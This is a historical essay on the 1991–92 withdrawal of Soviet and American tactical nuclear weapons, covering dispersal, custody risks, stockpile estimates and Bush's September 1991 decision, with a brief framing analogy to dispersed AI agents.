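# The 1991 withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, fears of losing control of them, and what this suggests for dispersed AI agents

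## Tactical nuclear weapons and the problem of keeping control of them

In the autumn of 1991 the American president, George H. W. Bush, and his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that they would withdraw or destroy most of their countries' tactical nuclear weapons. These were smaller weapons built for use on or near a battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and depth charges. Instead of signing a treaty, each leader declared what his own side would do and called on the other to match it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin added further pledges in January 1992. Historians call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. One reason for them was the fear that Moscow would lose control of warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. People now have a similar fear about autonomous AI systems, which many companies and individuals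 run at once and which nobody may be able to call back.

Strategic nuclear weapons are those carried by intercontinental missiles, missile submarines or heavy bombers. Tactical nuclear weapons, also called non-strategic, are meant for battlefield or regional use. Sources draw the line between the two differently. Woolf (2010), in *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, defines tactical weapons by purpose, as those the United States and the Soviet Union meant to use in support of troops in the field. Sokov, in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)*, defines them by range, with a limit of about 500 km for missiles launched from land and about 600 km for weapons launched from the air or the sea. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, set the limit at 5,500 km. These differences explain some of the disagreement over how many tactical weapons the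 Soviet Union had.

### Why armies spread them among their units

Most tactical warheads were made for guns, aircraft and ships that could also fire ordinary munitions and therefore belonged with the ordinary forces. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991), a secret paper since released in part, lists some 9,000 nuclear-capable artillery pieces in active Soviet units, about 6,700 nuclear-capable aircraft in the air and air defence forces, 158 surface ships and 224 submarines. Only some of these would have had a nuclear task in a war. But virtually every manoeuvre division had nuclear-capable guns in its artillery regiments, so the warheads had to be within reach of those divisions.

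The need to fire quickly was another reason to keep these weapons near the front. Soviet plans for them assumed a large offensive deep into Western Europe, and Western strategists commonly discussed "use them or lose them" situations, in which a unit must fire its nuclear weapons before the enemy destroys or captures them. A commander in that position could not use a shell stored a thousand kilometres to the rear. This led more or less directly to dispersal, the spreading of weapons over many places and holders. By early 1991, De Andreis and Calogero report, the Soviet Union apparently had tactical weapons in all fifteen of its republics. Its strategic weapons were in only four: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

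Tactical weapons were hard to control partly because of their numbers and locations, and partly because of the weapons themselves. An intercontinental missile weighs many tonnes, sits in a silo or a submarine, and has a crew that needs codes from the capital to fire it. Norris pointed out in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* in early 1992 that tactical weapons were easier to transport and more varied in design, and that some were quite old. The American analysts believed that Soviet special forces even had nuclear mines small enough for one man to carry. *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union, are Moscow's Nukes Safe?*, an undated note from the Association of the United States Army, concluded that the 15,000 or so tactical weapons "in the hands of units" deserved much greater concern than the strategic ones. That phrase overstates how close the troops were to the warheads, but the ranking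 was common.

### Custody, and three ways to lose it

Custody means physical possession of a weapon together with the ability to decide who may move or use it. One can exist without the other. A thief may have a warhead but no way to set it off, and a general staff may hold every code but be unable to retrieve a warhead from a depot surrounded by someone else's soldiers.

In *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (1992), Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had interviewed Soviet rocket officers, separates several dangers that people in 1991 tended to lump together as "loose nukes". Three of them concern the weapons themselves.

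Theft is the most familiar way to lose control of a warhead. Someone inside or outside the armed forces captures, buys or diverts one, perhaps to sell it abroad. Defenses against theft are mostly physical, including fences, guards, alarms and an accurate inventory. It also helps if the warhead can't be used without a code.

Seizure by a new political authority is a different problem, because the new holder need not break in. A republic that declares independence may claim the depots on its soil along with the barracks and railways, and it can offer the guards citizenship and a salary. It also has time to work on the weapons. Blair argues that technical safeguards last only for a finite period and that people who can work undisturbed will eventually get past virtually any of them, so a lock that would keep a gang out for a week might not stop a state with engineers and a year to spare.

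The danger of unauthorised use comes from the unit that holds the weapon, or a neighbouring one, because it has the gun or aircraft to deliver the weapon and knows how to use it. Blair traced this risk to a collapse of morale, discipline and loyalty, and fences do not reduce it. Preventing unauthorised use requires keeping the warhead away from the launcher, or the code away from both.

### Always and never

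Any system for controlling nuclear weapons must ensure that they always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. The weapons must always work because an enemy who believed that a well-designed first strike would leave the arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, which would weaken deterrence. They must never go off without authorisation because even one detonation would be a catastrophe and could set off a chain of escalation. Specialists also use the term positive control for making sure of authorised use and negative control for preventing any other use.

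Dispersal helps with "always" because it multiplies the targets an enemy would have to hit and shortens the delay between an order and a shot. But it hurts "never", because control can fail at every additional depot and with every additional officer who has the means to fire. Feaver argues that handing capability and authority down to lower echelons can spoil an enemy's plans for a first strike, but also raises the chance that someone fires without permission or in the confusion of battle.

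If an army stores warheads apart from their missiles, a mutinous crew cannot fire them and burning missile fuel cannot reach them, but a lawful order is delayed by the time it takes to bring warhead and missile together. De Andreis and Calogero judge that the Soviet leadership, centralised and suspicious by habit, leaned throughout towards preventing unauthorised or accidental use rather than ensuring that weapons could be fired on order, and kept almost all categories of its nuclear forces at a lower level of alert than the Americans did.

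A use lock, which keeps a warhead from being armed without a code held elsewhere, partly solves this problem. The American version is the permissive action link, or PAL, which members of Congress had pressed for. A locked weapon can sit near the front while the authority to use it stays in the rear. But the code must arrive over communications that a war may well have cut. Feaver points out a subtler problem, which is that the more tightly leaders try to control their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to devise work-arounds to do their jobs, and the leaders may not know about them.

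### Guards, locks and the 12th Main Directorate

To keep control of its tactical weapons, the Soviet Union relied heavily on dividing responsibility between separate groups. In peacetime, warheads for the ground forces and for aircraft stayed in bunkers away from their launchers. The guards belonged to a different organisation from the troops who would fire the weapons, and both groups had to take part in readying one. Norris also reports accounts of a sensor beneath each weapon that raised an alarm and signalled the central command if anyone moved the weapon improperly. The navy, however, loaded tactical warheads onto some ships and all submarines for routine patrols.

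The 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry (in Russian, 12th GUMO) oversaw the whole system. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, gives the fullest description of its work. The directorate took possession of each finished warhead from the factory, controlled its movements, serviced it, inspected its storage sites and set the security standards. It ran the large national depots itself. The depots close to combat units, however, belonged to the army, navy, air force and other services, each of which had its own nuclear directorate responsible for safety and accounting. Blair describes a simpler arrangement, in which an elite corps directly under the defence ministry looked after all warheads in storage. Handler's version is more detailed, and it fits later reports that the 12th Main Directorate took over the navy's and air force's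 weapons only in 1998. If he is right, moving a warhead from a front-line depot to a national one also transferred custody from one of the services to the 12th Main Directorate.

The evidence on use locks conflicts. *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the main Soviet military newspaper, claimed on 19 December 1991 that every tactical weapon had a lock against unauthorised use. Blair wrote a few months later that most tactical weapons lacked sufficient protection of this kind, and that the main safeguard for these weapons was on the container or the launcher. A Russian analyst cited by De Andreis and Calogero went further, describing old tactical warheads with unreliable mechanical devices or none at all. The newspaper had an obvious motive to reassure its readers, because the Soviet state was dissolving that week. The accounts may also be partly compatible if the newspaper was counting locks on launchers,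 which stop a gun crew from firing but do not protect a warhead that has already been stolen.

The US National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (September 1991) rates the Soviet controls as generally well suited to preventing seizure or unauthorised use, but acknowledges major uncertainties about what could break them, such as a nationwide civil war. It judges that much would depend on whether the General Staff held together. Blair agreed that beyond some level of disorder the organisation would fail, and then the locks, but nobody could say what that level was. The designers had planned for terrorists and perhaps a small mutiny, but hardly for the secession of the republics.

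### How many weapons, at how many sites

The November 1991 paper estimates the Soviet tactical stockpile at 7,500 to 15,000 warheads. Outside estimates are higher still. Handler compares two of these, one from July 1991 by the American researchers Robert Norris and William Arkin, and a later one by Alexei Arbatov, a Russian defence specialist and member of parliament.

| Warheads for | Director of Central Intelligence, November 1991 | Norris and Arkin, July 1991 | Arbatov, for 1991 |
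|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | 2,500–6,000 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Artillery | 1,500–3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nuclear land mines | 50–200 | no figure | 700 |
| Land-based air defence missiles | not counted | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Tactical aircraft | 2,000–3,500 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Navy, including its aircraft | 1,300–2,800 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Total | about 7,500–15,000 | 15,000 | 21,700 |

The estimates differ partly because the intelligence paper leaves out the warheads of the land-based air defence forces. Without them, Arbatov's total is 18,700, still well above the paper's maximum of 15,000. The largest difference is in weapons for tactical aircraft, where his 7,000 is twice the paper's upper figure. His total needs some caution because, as Handler notes, Arbatov could have reached it by subtracting the known strategic warheads from a published total of about 32,000, though Handler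 thinks it probably comes from independent sources.

The deeper cause is that nobody outside the Soviet Union could count the weapons in its bunkers. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that American intelligence had a good understanding of where the weapons were but no complete accounting of them. It estimated the whole arsenal, strategic and tactical, at 30,000 weapons, plus or minus 5,000. The Pentagon estimated in September 1994 that Russia had 6,000 to 13,000 tactical weapons, while the head of US Strategic Command put the number at 17,000 to 22,000 in March 1998. Russia was dismantling warheads during that period, so the increase almost certainly came from differences in how the weapons were estimated. These uncertainties do not show that Moscow had lost count. A general of the 12th Main Directorate said in December 1991 that every warhead had a serial number that inspectors could use to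 follow it from production to dismantlement.

Estimates of the number of storage sites are a little firmer. The Director of Central Intelligence's analysts placed the tactical warheads at 146 sites, of which 118 served particular combat units and 28 were larger national depots. Almost 60% were in Russia, and most of the rest were in Ukraine and Belarus. Later American statements give totals of 500 or 600 storage sites, but those totals also cover strategic weapons, and one includes Eastern Europe.

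The number of sites matters because control can fail at any one of them. De Andreis and Calogero write that, other things being equal, weapons are harder to keep control of when they are more numerous and more dispersed. Suppose each site has the same chance *p* of losing a weapon in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss among *n* sites is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 13.6% a year for 146 sites and about 2.8% for 28. The 0.1% is invented. No one has data from which to estimate the real rate, so only the comparison between the two results is useful.

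The calculation also rests on generous assumptions. It fits theft best and political seizure badly, because a declaration of independence would have put every depot in a republic at risk on the same day, and the risk to each depot depended on which side of the new border it stood. The calculation also ignores the size of depots. A national depot holds more warheads, so a failure there could be worse, though Handler suggests that a few large stores may be easier to guard and account for than many small ones.

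Moving the weapons also carries risk. The National Intelligence Council's memorandum warned that large or unplanned movements, especially by road or rail, would expose weapons to seizure and sabotage, and that ethnic groups with a grievance had already blockaded some rail lines. Suppose that clearing each of the 118 unit depots takes one convoy, and that each convoy runs the same invented risk of 0.1%. The whole move then carries about an 11.1% chance of losing at least one weapon, slightly more than the risk that consolidation removes in its first year. But that reduction recurs every year, so a government that expects the disorder to last should move its weapons, and should try to do so before the disorder spreads to the railways. Blair found no reports of any loss of control during the relocations to Russia.

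### From the Berlin Wall to the end of the Soviet Union

All this took place within about two years. The sharpest shock was the attempted coup of August 1991, when senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to take power. The coup alarmed Washington and exposed the top of the nuclear chain of command. Three men held briefcases with launch codes for the strategic forces: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. De Andreis and Calogero think the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, may have had access to all three briefcases for a day or two, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. Blair judges that the coup left the command system compromised and degraded, but that the system kept strict control against unauthorised use throughout.

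- **9 November 1989:** East Germany opens the Berlin Wall.
- **16 July 1990:** Ukraine's parliament declares the republic sovereign and affirms the principle of non-nuclear status.
- **3 October 1990:** East and West Germany unite, with Soviet troops still stationed in the east.
- **1 July 1991:** The remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolve it.
- **19–21 August 1991:** The coup attempt in Moscow fails.
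- **24 August 1991:** Ukraine's parliament declares independence.
- **6 September 1991:** Moscow recognises the independence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.
- **27 September and 5 October 1991:** Bush, then Gorbachev, announces the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons.
- **1 December 1991:** Ukrainians vote overwhelmingly for independence.
- **8 December 1991:** The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus proclaim a Commonwealth of Independent States in place of the union.
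- **21 December 1991:** Eight more republics join the Commonwealth at Almaty, in Kazakhstan.
- **25–26 December 1991:** Gorbachev resigns, and the next day the upper chamber of the Soviet parliament votes the Soviet Union out of existence.

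## The first Soviet withdrawals, from Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and the Baltic states, 1989 to 1991

When Bush gave his speech in September 1991, the Soviet army had already spent about two years taking tactical warheads out of Eastern Europe, and at least a year taking them out of the more restless Soviet republics. It withdrew them from Eastern Europe mostly because Gorbachev wanted arms control and the new governments there wanted Soviet forces gone. Fear of losing the weapons played a much larger part in the withdrawals from the Soviet republics.

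### Eastern Europe

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union kept tactical warheads at about two dozen sites in Eastern Europe. De Andreis and Calogero count some 2,100 for the ground forces and 900 for the air forces. Plans to remove them predated the upheavals of late 1989. Handler attributes the plans to Gorbachev's arms-control campaign, the age of some of the weapons, and the more defensive military doctrine that Moscow adopted in 1986 and 1987. In May 1989 Gorbachev promised to withdraw 500 warheads (284 for missiles, 166 for aircraft and 50 for artillery). In July he offered to remove every short-range nuclear weapon from Eastern Europe if the United States did the same in the NATO countries. The 500 warheads were back in the Soviet Union by 20 December.

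In June 1990, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised to withdraw another 1,500 warheads. He made the promise at a conference in Copenhagen, in front of the foreign ministers of 35 countries, according to the Roanoke Times' *Soviets to Cut Missiles* (1990). Together, the two promises covered about two thirds of the warheads in Eastern Europe.

Meanwhile, the new governments in the region were negotiating the departure of Soviet troops, so the warheads would have had to leave with them anyway. The two main accounts give slightly different dates.

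| Country | Last warheads out, De Andreis and Calogero | Last warheads out, Handler | Soviet troops, Handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | mid-1989 | summer 1990 | left between March 1990 and June 1991 |
| Poland | early 1990 | first half of 1990 | began leaving in April 1991 |
| Czechoslovakia | May 1990 | March 1990 | left between February 1990 and June 1991 |
| East Germany | August 1991 | June or July 1991 | still there in October 1991 |

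The dates differ most for Hungary. Handler's is better supported because it rests on statements by the Soviet defence ministry and a retired Hungarian general. Bulgaria is missing from the table because nobody has established whether it held warheads. A Russian newspaper claimed in 1996 that it had, and that the depots closed in 1988, but Handler found no official confirmation.

In all four countries the warheads left before the last of the troops. In Poland the bunkers were empty by the middle of 1990, about nine months before the first soldiers went home. An army worried about theft would remove its warheads early, but so would an army that no longer planned to advance into Western Europe and no longer needed nuclear shells near the front. Neither account shows that the Soviets timed the withdrawals out of fear of theft. The last warheads to leave were those in East Germany, which had also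 been the most important forward position.

### The Caucasus

No treaty or foreign government obliged the army to move warheads that were inside the Soviet Union. But the army had reason to worry about the warheads in the Caucasus, where violence between Armenians and Azerbaijanis broke out in 1988 and a major earthquake struck Armenia that December.

Russian officers later gave different reasons for the removals. Lieutenant General Vladimir Korotkov said in January 1992 that they had begun because the military feared another earthquake. Western diplomats said in 1990 that Washington had quietly raised a similar concern with Moscow after the earlier earthquake drew attention to poor Soviet construction. Lieutenant General Sergei Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate said instead that the military had advance information about possible widespread violence and had removed the weapons long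 before the ethnic strife began. Taken literally, that would put the removal before 1988, which is hard to believe, and Zelentsov may have been overstating the military's foresight.

General Viktor Samsonov, who had commanded the military district covering Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, said that all its nuclear weapons had been removed before the summer of 1990. He was probably the officer best placed to know the date. When Russia's vice-president claimed in 1992 that some were still there, Samsonov checked again and found none.

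### Did Azerbaijani nationalists try to seize a warhead?

In January 1990 anti-Armenian riots broke out in Azerbaijan. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Fighting Grows; Emergency Declared* (1990) reported that Moscow was sending troops to the region against what it called attempts to overthrow Soviet power. Soviet forces took control of Baku, the capital, on 20 January. More than a hundred people died in the street fighting, according to UCDP's *Russia (Soviet Union): Azerbaijan*, part of a Swedish database of armed conflicts.

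*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, a 2018 policy brief by Sokov and Potter, states as fact that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose coalition of opposition groups, tried to seize nuclear weapons. Its only reference for this is Sokov's earlier chapter, *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* (2013). Sokov worked in the Soviet foreign ministry in 1990, but he does not claim to have learned of the episode there. His chapter is much more careful than the brief, and describes three reported incidents from different sources.

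The first account comes from a 2004 article by the Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok. He wrote that nationalists attacked an air defence unit near Baku that looked after nuclear weapons. They captured its commander but failed to take the site, because the soldiers had been ordered to dig trenches before the attack. Sokov found no independent confirmation, and he relies on Wikipedia for the number of such units in Azerbaijan.

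The second was at a military airfield near Baku, where at least three bombers were preparing to fly warheads to Russia. A crowd, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway. Word then reached the base that trucks or buses full of armed men were approaching. One of the bombers fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire towards the crowd until people scattered, and the aircraft took off. Sokov heard this in the summer of 1991 from a participant who insisted on anonymity, and a source from a different agency confirmed the outline that autumn.

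The third, which the journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn described in a 1997 book, is a 24-hour battle at a naval base that supposedly held nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts the base had any, because the Soviet navy meant its nuclear weapons for use against the American fleet and faced no major enemy on the Caspian Sea. He also thinks the Cockburns and Khodarenok may have been describing the same attack.

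The claim predates these sources. Handler traces it to the *Washington Times*, which in February 1990 quoted an unnamed American intelligence official as saying that armed dissidents "almost captured a nuclear weapon". The following month Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, denied that extremists had attempted this. Handler leaves the matter open, noting that the attackers may have attacked some other military site or that the warheads may already have been removed.

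The airfield incident is the best supported, since it has a witness and some corroboration. But in that account the armed men never arrive, and the people at the base only inferred that they wanted the warheads. A deliberate attempt to capture a nuclear weapon is therefore possible but unproven, and Sokov and Potter should not have presented it as established. *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, in The National Interest, had no better grounds for putting the chance of a separatist group ever capturing a nuclear weapon at "virtually zero". It also accused Soviet officials of playing on Western anxieties to get money.

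There is better evidence that Moscow feared an attack. CIA director William Webster said in February 1990 that the Soviet Union had sent extra troops to protect the storage site. Velikhov denied the attack but thought troops were sent partly because of such sites around Baku.

### When Moscow cleared the other republics

According to Sokov, the events in Baku set off a withdrawal from almost all the republics, which lasted through 1990 and probably into early 1991. He believes that by that spring only Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan still had tactical weapons. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* gives the same dates but takes them from an earlier book by Sokov, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Blair, a separate source, told a committee of the US Congress in July 1991 that the removals had reportedly begun in 1990 and were more or less complete by the time of the Gulf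 War in early 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crisis in the Kremlin* (1991). He doubted that any nuclear weapons remained in the Baltic states.

De Andreis and Calogero date the Baltic withdrawal later. They agree that Armenia and Azerbaijan were clear of nuclear weapons well before the coup attempt of August 1991, but say the warheads left Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania only after it, when those states became independent. Subtracting these five from the fifteen republics leaves ten with nuclear weapons when Bush spoke. The only source they cite in this passage is a newspaper article of 28 August 1991. Moscow had not yet recognised Baltic independence, so the article could hardly have described a withdrawal that came after independence.

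American intelligence analysts were more cautious than either side of this dispute. In a memorandum based on information up to 16 September 1991, the National Intelligence Council judged that the Soviet military had removed "some warheads" from storage sites in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and the Baltic states. It did not say how many remained. This wording fits both a complete withdrawal that the analysts could not verify and a half-finished one.

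Central Asia probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Zelentsov said that the last tactical warheads left Central Asia and Kazakhstan during 1991, leaving them only in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus by the end of the year. Sokov and Potter's brief says that the removals were unfinished when Bush spoke, which contradicts Sokov's chapter but fits Zelentsov's dates. A senior American official was still "not 100% sure" in December that the smaller republics were clear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fears Arms Race Among Soviet States*. The same article said that more than 2,000 tactical weapons had been outside the four core republics, about 370 of them in Central Asia.

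The presidents of the Central Asian republics did not always know what had happened to the nuclear weapons on their territory. In February 1992 Turkmenistan's president told the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that his country had three sets of tactical nuclear weapons. Baker already knew from American agencies that Moscow had disarmed and deactivated them without telling the Turkmens.

The Caucasus was probably clear of tactical nuclear weapons by the summer of 1990, the Baltic states by the middle of 1991, and Central Asia later that year. The Baltic date is the least certain, because it depends heavily on Blair, who was repeating reports. If these dates are roughly right, neither the August coup nor Bush's speech can have caused most of the withdrawals from the smaller republics.

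Corin goes further and concludes that many American concerns after the coup were exaggerated. That may be true of the smaller republics, but according to the December figures, they had held only about one in eight of the roughly 17,000 Soviet tactical weapons. The large stocks in Ukraine and Belarus did not leave until 1992.

### The General Staff and the danger of moving warheads

The US National Intelligence Council said that the General Staff, the central command of the Soviet armed forces, had the pivotal role in nuclear security. Only an authority above the separate services could order all the depots in a region cleared. The council believed that the military leadership had been increasingly worried about threats from inside the country since the late 1980s. The leadership also had reason to hurry, because by September 1991 six republics had declared themselves free of nuclear weapons,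 and others, including Armenia and Georgia, had claimed the Soviet military installations on their soil.

The military also guarded the remaining depots more heavily. In November 1990 Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov declared that nuclear weapons would stay in the hands of the unified Soviet armed forces, and his ministry then began what it called a special programme. Before the coup, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that elite units would protect the tactical depots and had permission to fire on attackers. Helicopters and airborne troops stood ready to seal off the area around a depot and crush any attack. The ministry was also reconsidering its electronic locks. This account comes from an official whose job was to reassure people, but the permission to shoot suggests that the danger was real. Attacks on military installations had become common in the Caucasus before dropping off sharply.

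Guards and paratroopers can protect a fixed site, but a warhead in transit is harder to defend, which is why the National Intelligence Council warned about hurried moves by road and rail. The Baku airfield story, if true, shows the same danger with aircraft, since the crowd and the supposed attackers came when the warheads were already on their way out. The worry lasted until at least 1995, when General Yevgeny Maslin, then responsible for the security of Russian warheads, said that terrorists could seize weapons in transit, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are*.

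Haste also affected the records, which active and retired officers told Sokov in the early 1990s were often poorly kept during the withdrawals. Crews took warheads to whichever depot was nearest or had room, and some depots ended up holding more than their safe maximum. Sokov believes that nobody tried to match the records against the actual weapons until 1996, when the politician Alexander Lebed set up a commission to do so. Its head announced in 2004 that the records and weapons all matched, and no credible evidence of a missing warhead has appeared. For several years, though, Moscow could not have been sure that it had every warhead. No loss had been reported, but the records might not have shown one.

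### How far fear explains the withdrawals

Of the withdrawals between 1989 and 1992, those from the Caucasus are the clearest case of a government moving its weapons because it feared losing them. Moscow could gain nothing from them in negotiations because it did not admit to them. It announced its cuts in Eastern Europe in front of foreign ministers, but it denied reports in June 1990 that it was moving warheads out of troubled republics. In September the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, acknowledged such moves in an interview with the *Washington Post*, but within a week the defence ministry was denying them again.

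Secrecy alone does not prove the motive, because the Soviet military concealed the location of nearly all its warheads and would not have wanted to show weakness to separatists. The earthquake also complicates the case, because a collapsing bunker and an armed crowd are different dangers. The Baltic withdrawals may also have had a diplomatic purpose. In October 1989, three months before Baku, Gorbachev told an audience in Finland that Soviet tactical weapons could no longer reach northern Europe from their positions, which suggests that some had already been moved.

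It also helped that the withdrawals demanded little of the General Staff. It needed nobody's agreement, and it was moving weapons within its own country. It lost some readiness on the periphery, where a major war was least likely to be decided, but kept all its warheads. Most went to better-defended central depots, and Moscow made no general promise to destroy them until Gorbachev answered Bush in October 1991.

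## The American decision of September 1991

By the time Bush spoke on 27 September 1991, the Soviet army had emptied the depots in most of the smaller republics, though American officials knew this only in part. Thousands of warheads were still in Ukraine and Belarus. The United States had no power to move them, but it could give up similar weapons of its own and publicly ask Moscow to do the same. Bush's advisers worked out such an offer in about three weeks. Several of them also wanted to get rid of the American weapons for reasons largely unrelated to the Soviet weapons.

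### American worries during the coup

When the coup began on 19 August, American officials were unsure whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the General Staff controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). Corin adds that American intelligence noticed "anomalies" involving the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based intercontinental missiles, but does not say what they were. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, an analysis published just after Bush's speech, reported that Soviet commanders returned their mobile missiles to their garages during the coup to reassure other countries. American analysts may have seen that movement before they understood the reason for it.

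These worries were about long-range missiles and the men with the launch codes, and removing nuclear artillery shells from Ukraine would not have addressed them. The tactical weapons became urgent because the failed coup hastened the break-up of the Soviet Union. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, drew on interviews with American participants and found that they kept worrying about Soviet command after Gorbachev's return because his government was so weak. Koch considers it perhaps even more important that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were about to become independent and would inherit the warheads on their territory.

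### Three weeks in September

Bush spent the end of August at his family's summer home in Kennebunkport, Maine. Over the Labor Day weekend he and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, discussed cuts in both tactical and strategic weapons. The first ideas for the tactical cuts came from Scowcroft.

On 5 September Bush chaired a National Security Council meeting about the future of the Soviet Union. His deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, later wrote that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had already expressed doubts to Bush about further cuts. At the meeting Bush asked whether the military could do anything to save money and to signal that the United States recognised "a new world out there". He wanted a "handful" of proposals that "would put us on the offense", he and Scowcroft wrote in their memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes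 declassified documents.

General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, passed the task to the Joint Staff, where it went to Brigadier General Gary Curtin. Until July, Curtin had represented the chiefs in the negotiations for START, the treaty on strategic weapons. On the morning of 6 September he met officers from the four services. At first they tried to hold something back to trade with the Soviets later, as arms negotiators usually do. Curtin told them that Powell wanted steps the United States could take at once. The group finished a wide-ranging package within days, with little discussion of its purpose. Curtin told Koch that it was a "bizarre process" for people used to arms negotiations, and he was surprised when Powell endorsed every recommendation.

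Normally the Joint Staff would have cleared such proposals with the civilian policy staff in Cheney's office. This time the package went straight to Powell and then to Cheney, who showed it to only a few of the civilians. They added the challenge to Moscow to reciprocate and wanted to keep part of the navy's stock, although many senior naval officers would gladly have given up every nuclear weapon except the missiles on strategic submarines. Sokov and Potter also hold the civilians responsible for keeping a significant portion of the cruise missile warheads. Under Cheney's compromise, all tactical weapons would leave the fleet, but the government would destroy only about half of them and store the rest.

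By Curtin's recollection, the officers who chose the weapons therefore gave little thought to Soviet custody of nuclear weapons. The civilians who turned the package into an offer to Moscow were the people most reluctant to give up American weapons.

Accounts differ on what happened when the plan reached Bush. The Los Angeles Times reported that Cheney first brought him a plan that covered only the navy, and that Bush rejected it and asked for one covering all tactical weapons, which Cheney brought him on 16 September. According to Koch, Bush approved the Pentagon's proposals unchanged. Koch's version fits better with the speed of Curtin's group, which had a broad package ready well before 16 September. The newspaper also relied on Bush's advisers, who had an interest in showing him as the one who demanded more. But Koch's interviewees were recalling events from some twenty years earlier.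 Cheney had also opposed giving up nuclear artillery that spring, so he may well have tried something narrower first. All of Koch's interviewees agreed that Bush was the driving force.

Few other officials knew of the plan. Arms control specialists at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not help prepare the package, and the CIA supplied data on Soviet nuclear forces without learning why the Pentagon wanted it. This secrecy saved time because officials who might have objected, or asked for a treaty, had no chance to do so. START had taken almost a decade to negotiate, and Bush could not count on Gorbachev remaining in office for another year.

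### The offer to Moscow

On the morning of 27 September Bush telephoned Gorbachev, who had received a letter outlining the plan and shown it to his defence and foreign ministries. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) records that Gorbachev checked whether the United States was acting unilaterally and calling on the Soviet Union to consider its own steps, and Bush confirmed that it was. Bush also proposed talks on dismantling warheads safely, making weapons more secure and improving command and control. Gorbachev responded positively in principle but asked for details.

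Bush said he wanted to tell Yeltsin too but did not know where he was. Bush reached him later that day. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany also heard of the plan only hours before the public did, so they had no real chance to change it. In a shorter paper with the same title as the case study, Koch (2018) writes that Yeltsin, François Mitterrand and Helmut Kohl welcomed the plan without qualification, while John Major raised two issues but apparently did not oppose it.

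Bush had moved the speech to 8 p.m. in Washington, when more Americans would be watching, although that was 3 a.m. in Moscow. *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (Bush, 1991) began with the Soviet peoples' turn to democracy and promised them American help in building new institutions. Bush then announced the cuts, and also took the strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles.

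None of the cuts in American forces depended on a Soviet reply. Washington needed Moscow's agreement only for talks on warhead security and missile defence, and for a proposed ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Even the ban was partly about custody. Corin reports that officials privately described it as a major step towards removing nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Kazakhstan, because all the intercontinental missiles there carried multiple warheads.

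The United States planned no formal verification for the ground-launched and naval weapons, according to fact sheets attached to Cheney's order of 28 September, *Reducing the United States Nuclear Arsenal* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1991). Officials were willing to discuss confidence-building measures and hoped that the new Soviet openness would help. Negotiating inspections would have taken time that Bush did not think he had, but without inspections he could not be sure that the Soviets had collected the warheads he was worried about.

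### The weapons by class

The speech treated ground-launched weapons, naval weapons and aircraft bombs very differently. The figures below come mainly from Koch's 2018 paper, but those for weapons at sea come from *Getting Rid of the Nukes* (1991), by the naval writer Polmar.

| Class | American weapons in 1991 | American decision | What Bush asked of Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched: artillery shells and Lance missile warheads | about 2,100, of which 1,700 were in Europe | destroy all | destroy all, including land mines and air defence warheads |
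| Naval: cruise missiles, bombs and depth bombs | about 500 at sea and hundreds more ashore | take all off ships and naval air bases, destroy about half, store the rest | the same, but destroy "many" |
| Air force bombs in Europe | about 1,400 | no cut in the speech; NATO cut them to about 700 in October | nothing |

**Ground-launched weapons.** The United States destroyed about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 warheads for the Lance, a short-range battlefield missile, after bringing them home from Europe. It also destroyed another 400 shells and Lance warheads that were already in the country. Polmar, writing in November 1991, gives 1,300 shells and 850 Lance missiles, almost the same total. This left the army with no nuclear weapons. Britain also gave up its Lance and nuclear artillery roles, as a minister told the House of Commons in October (Hansard 1991), but it had little choice, since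 the warheads were American.

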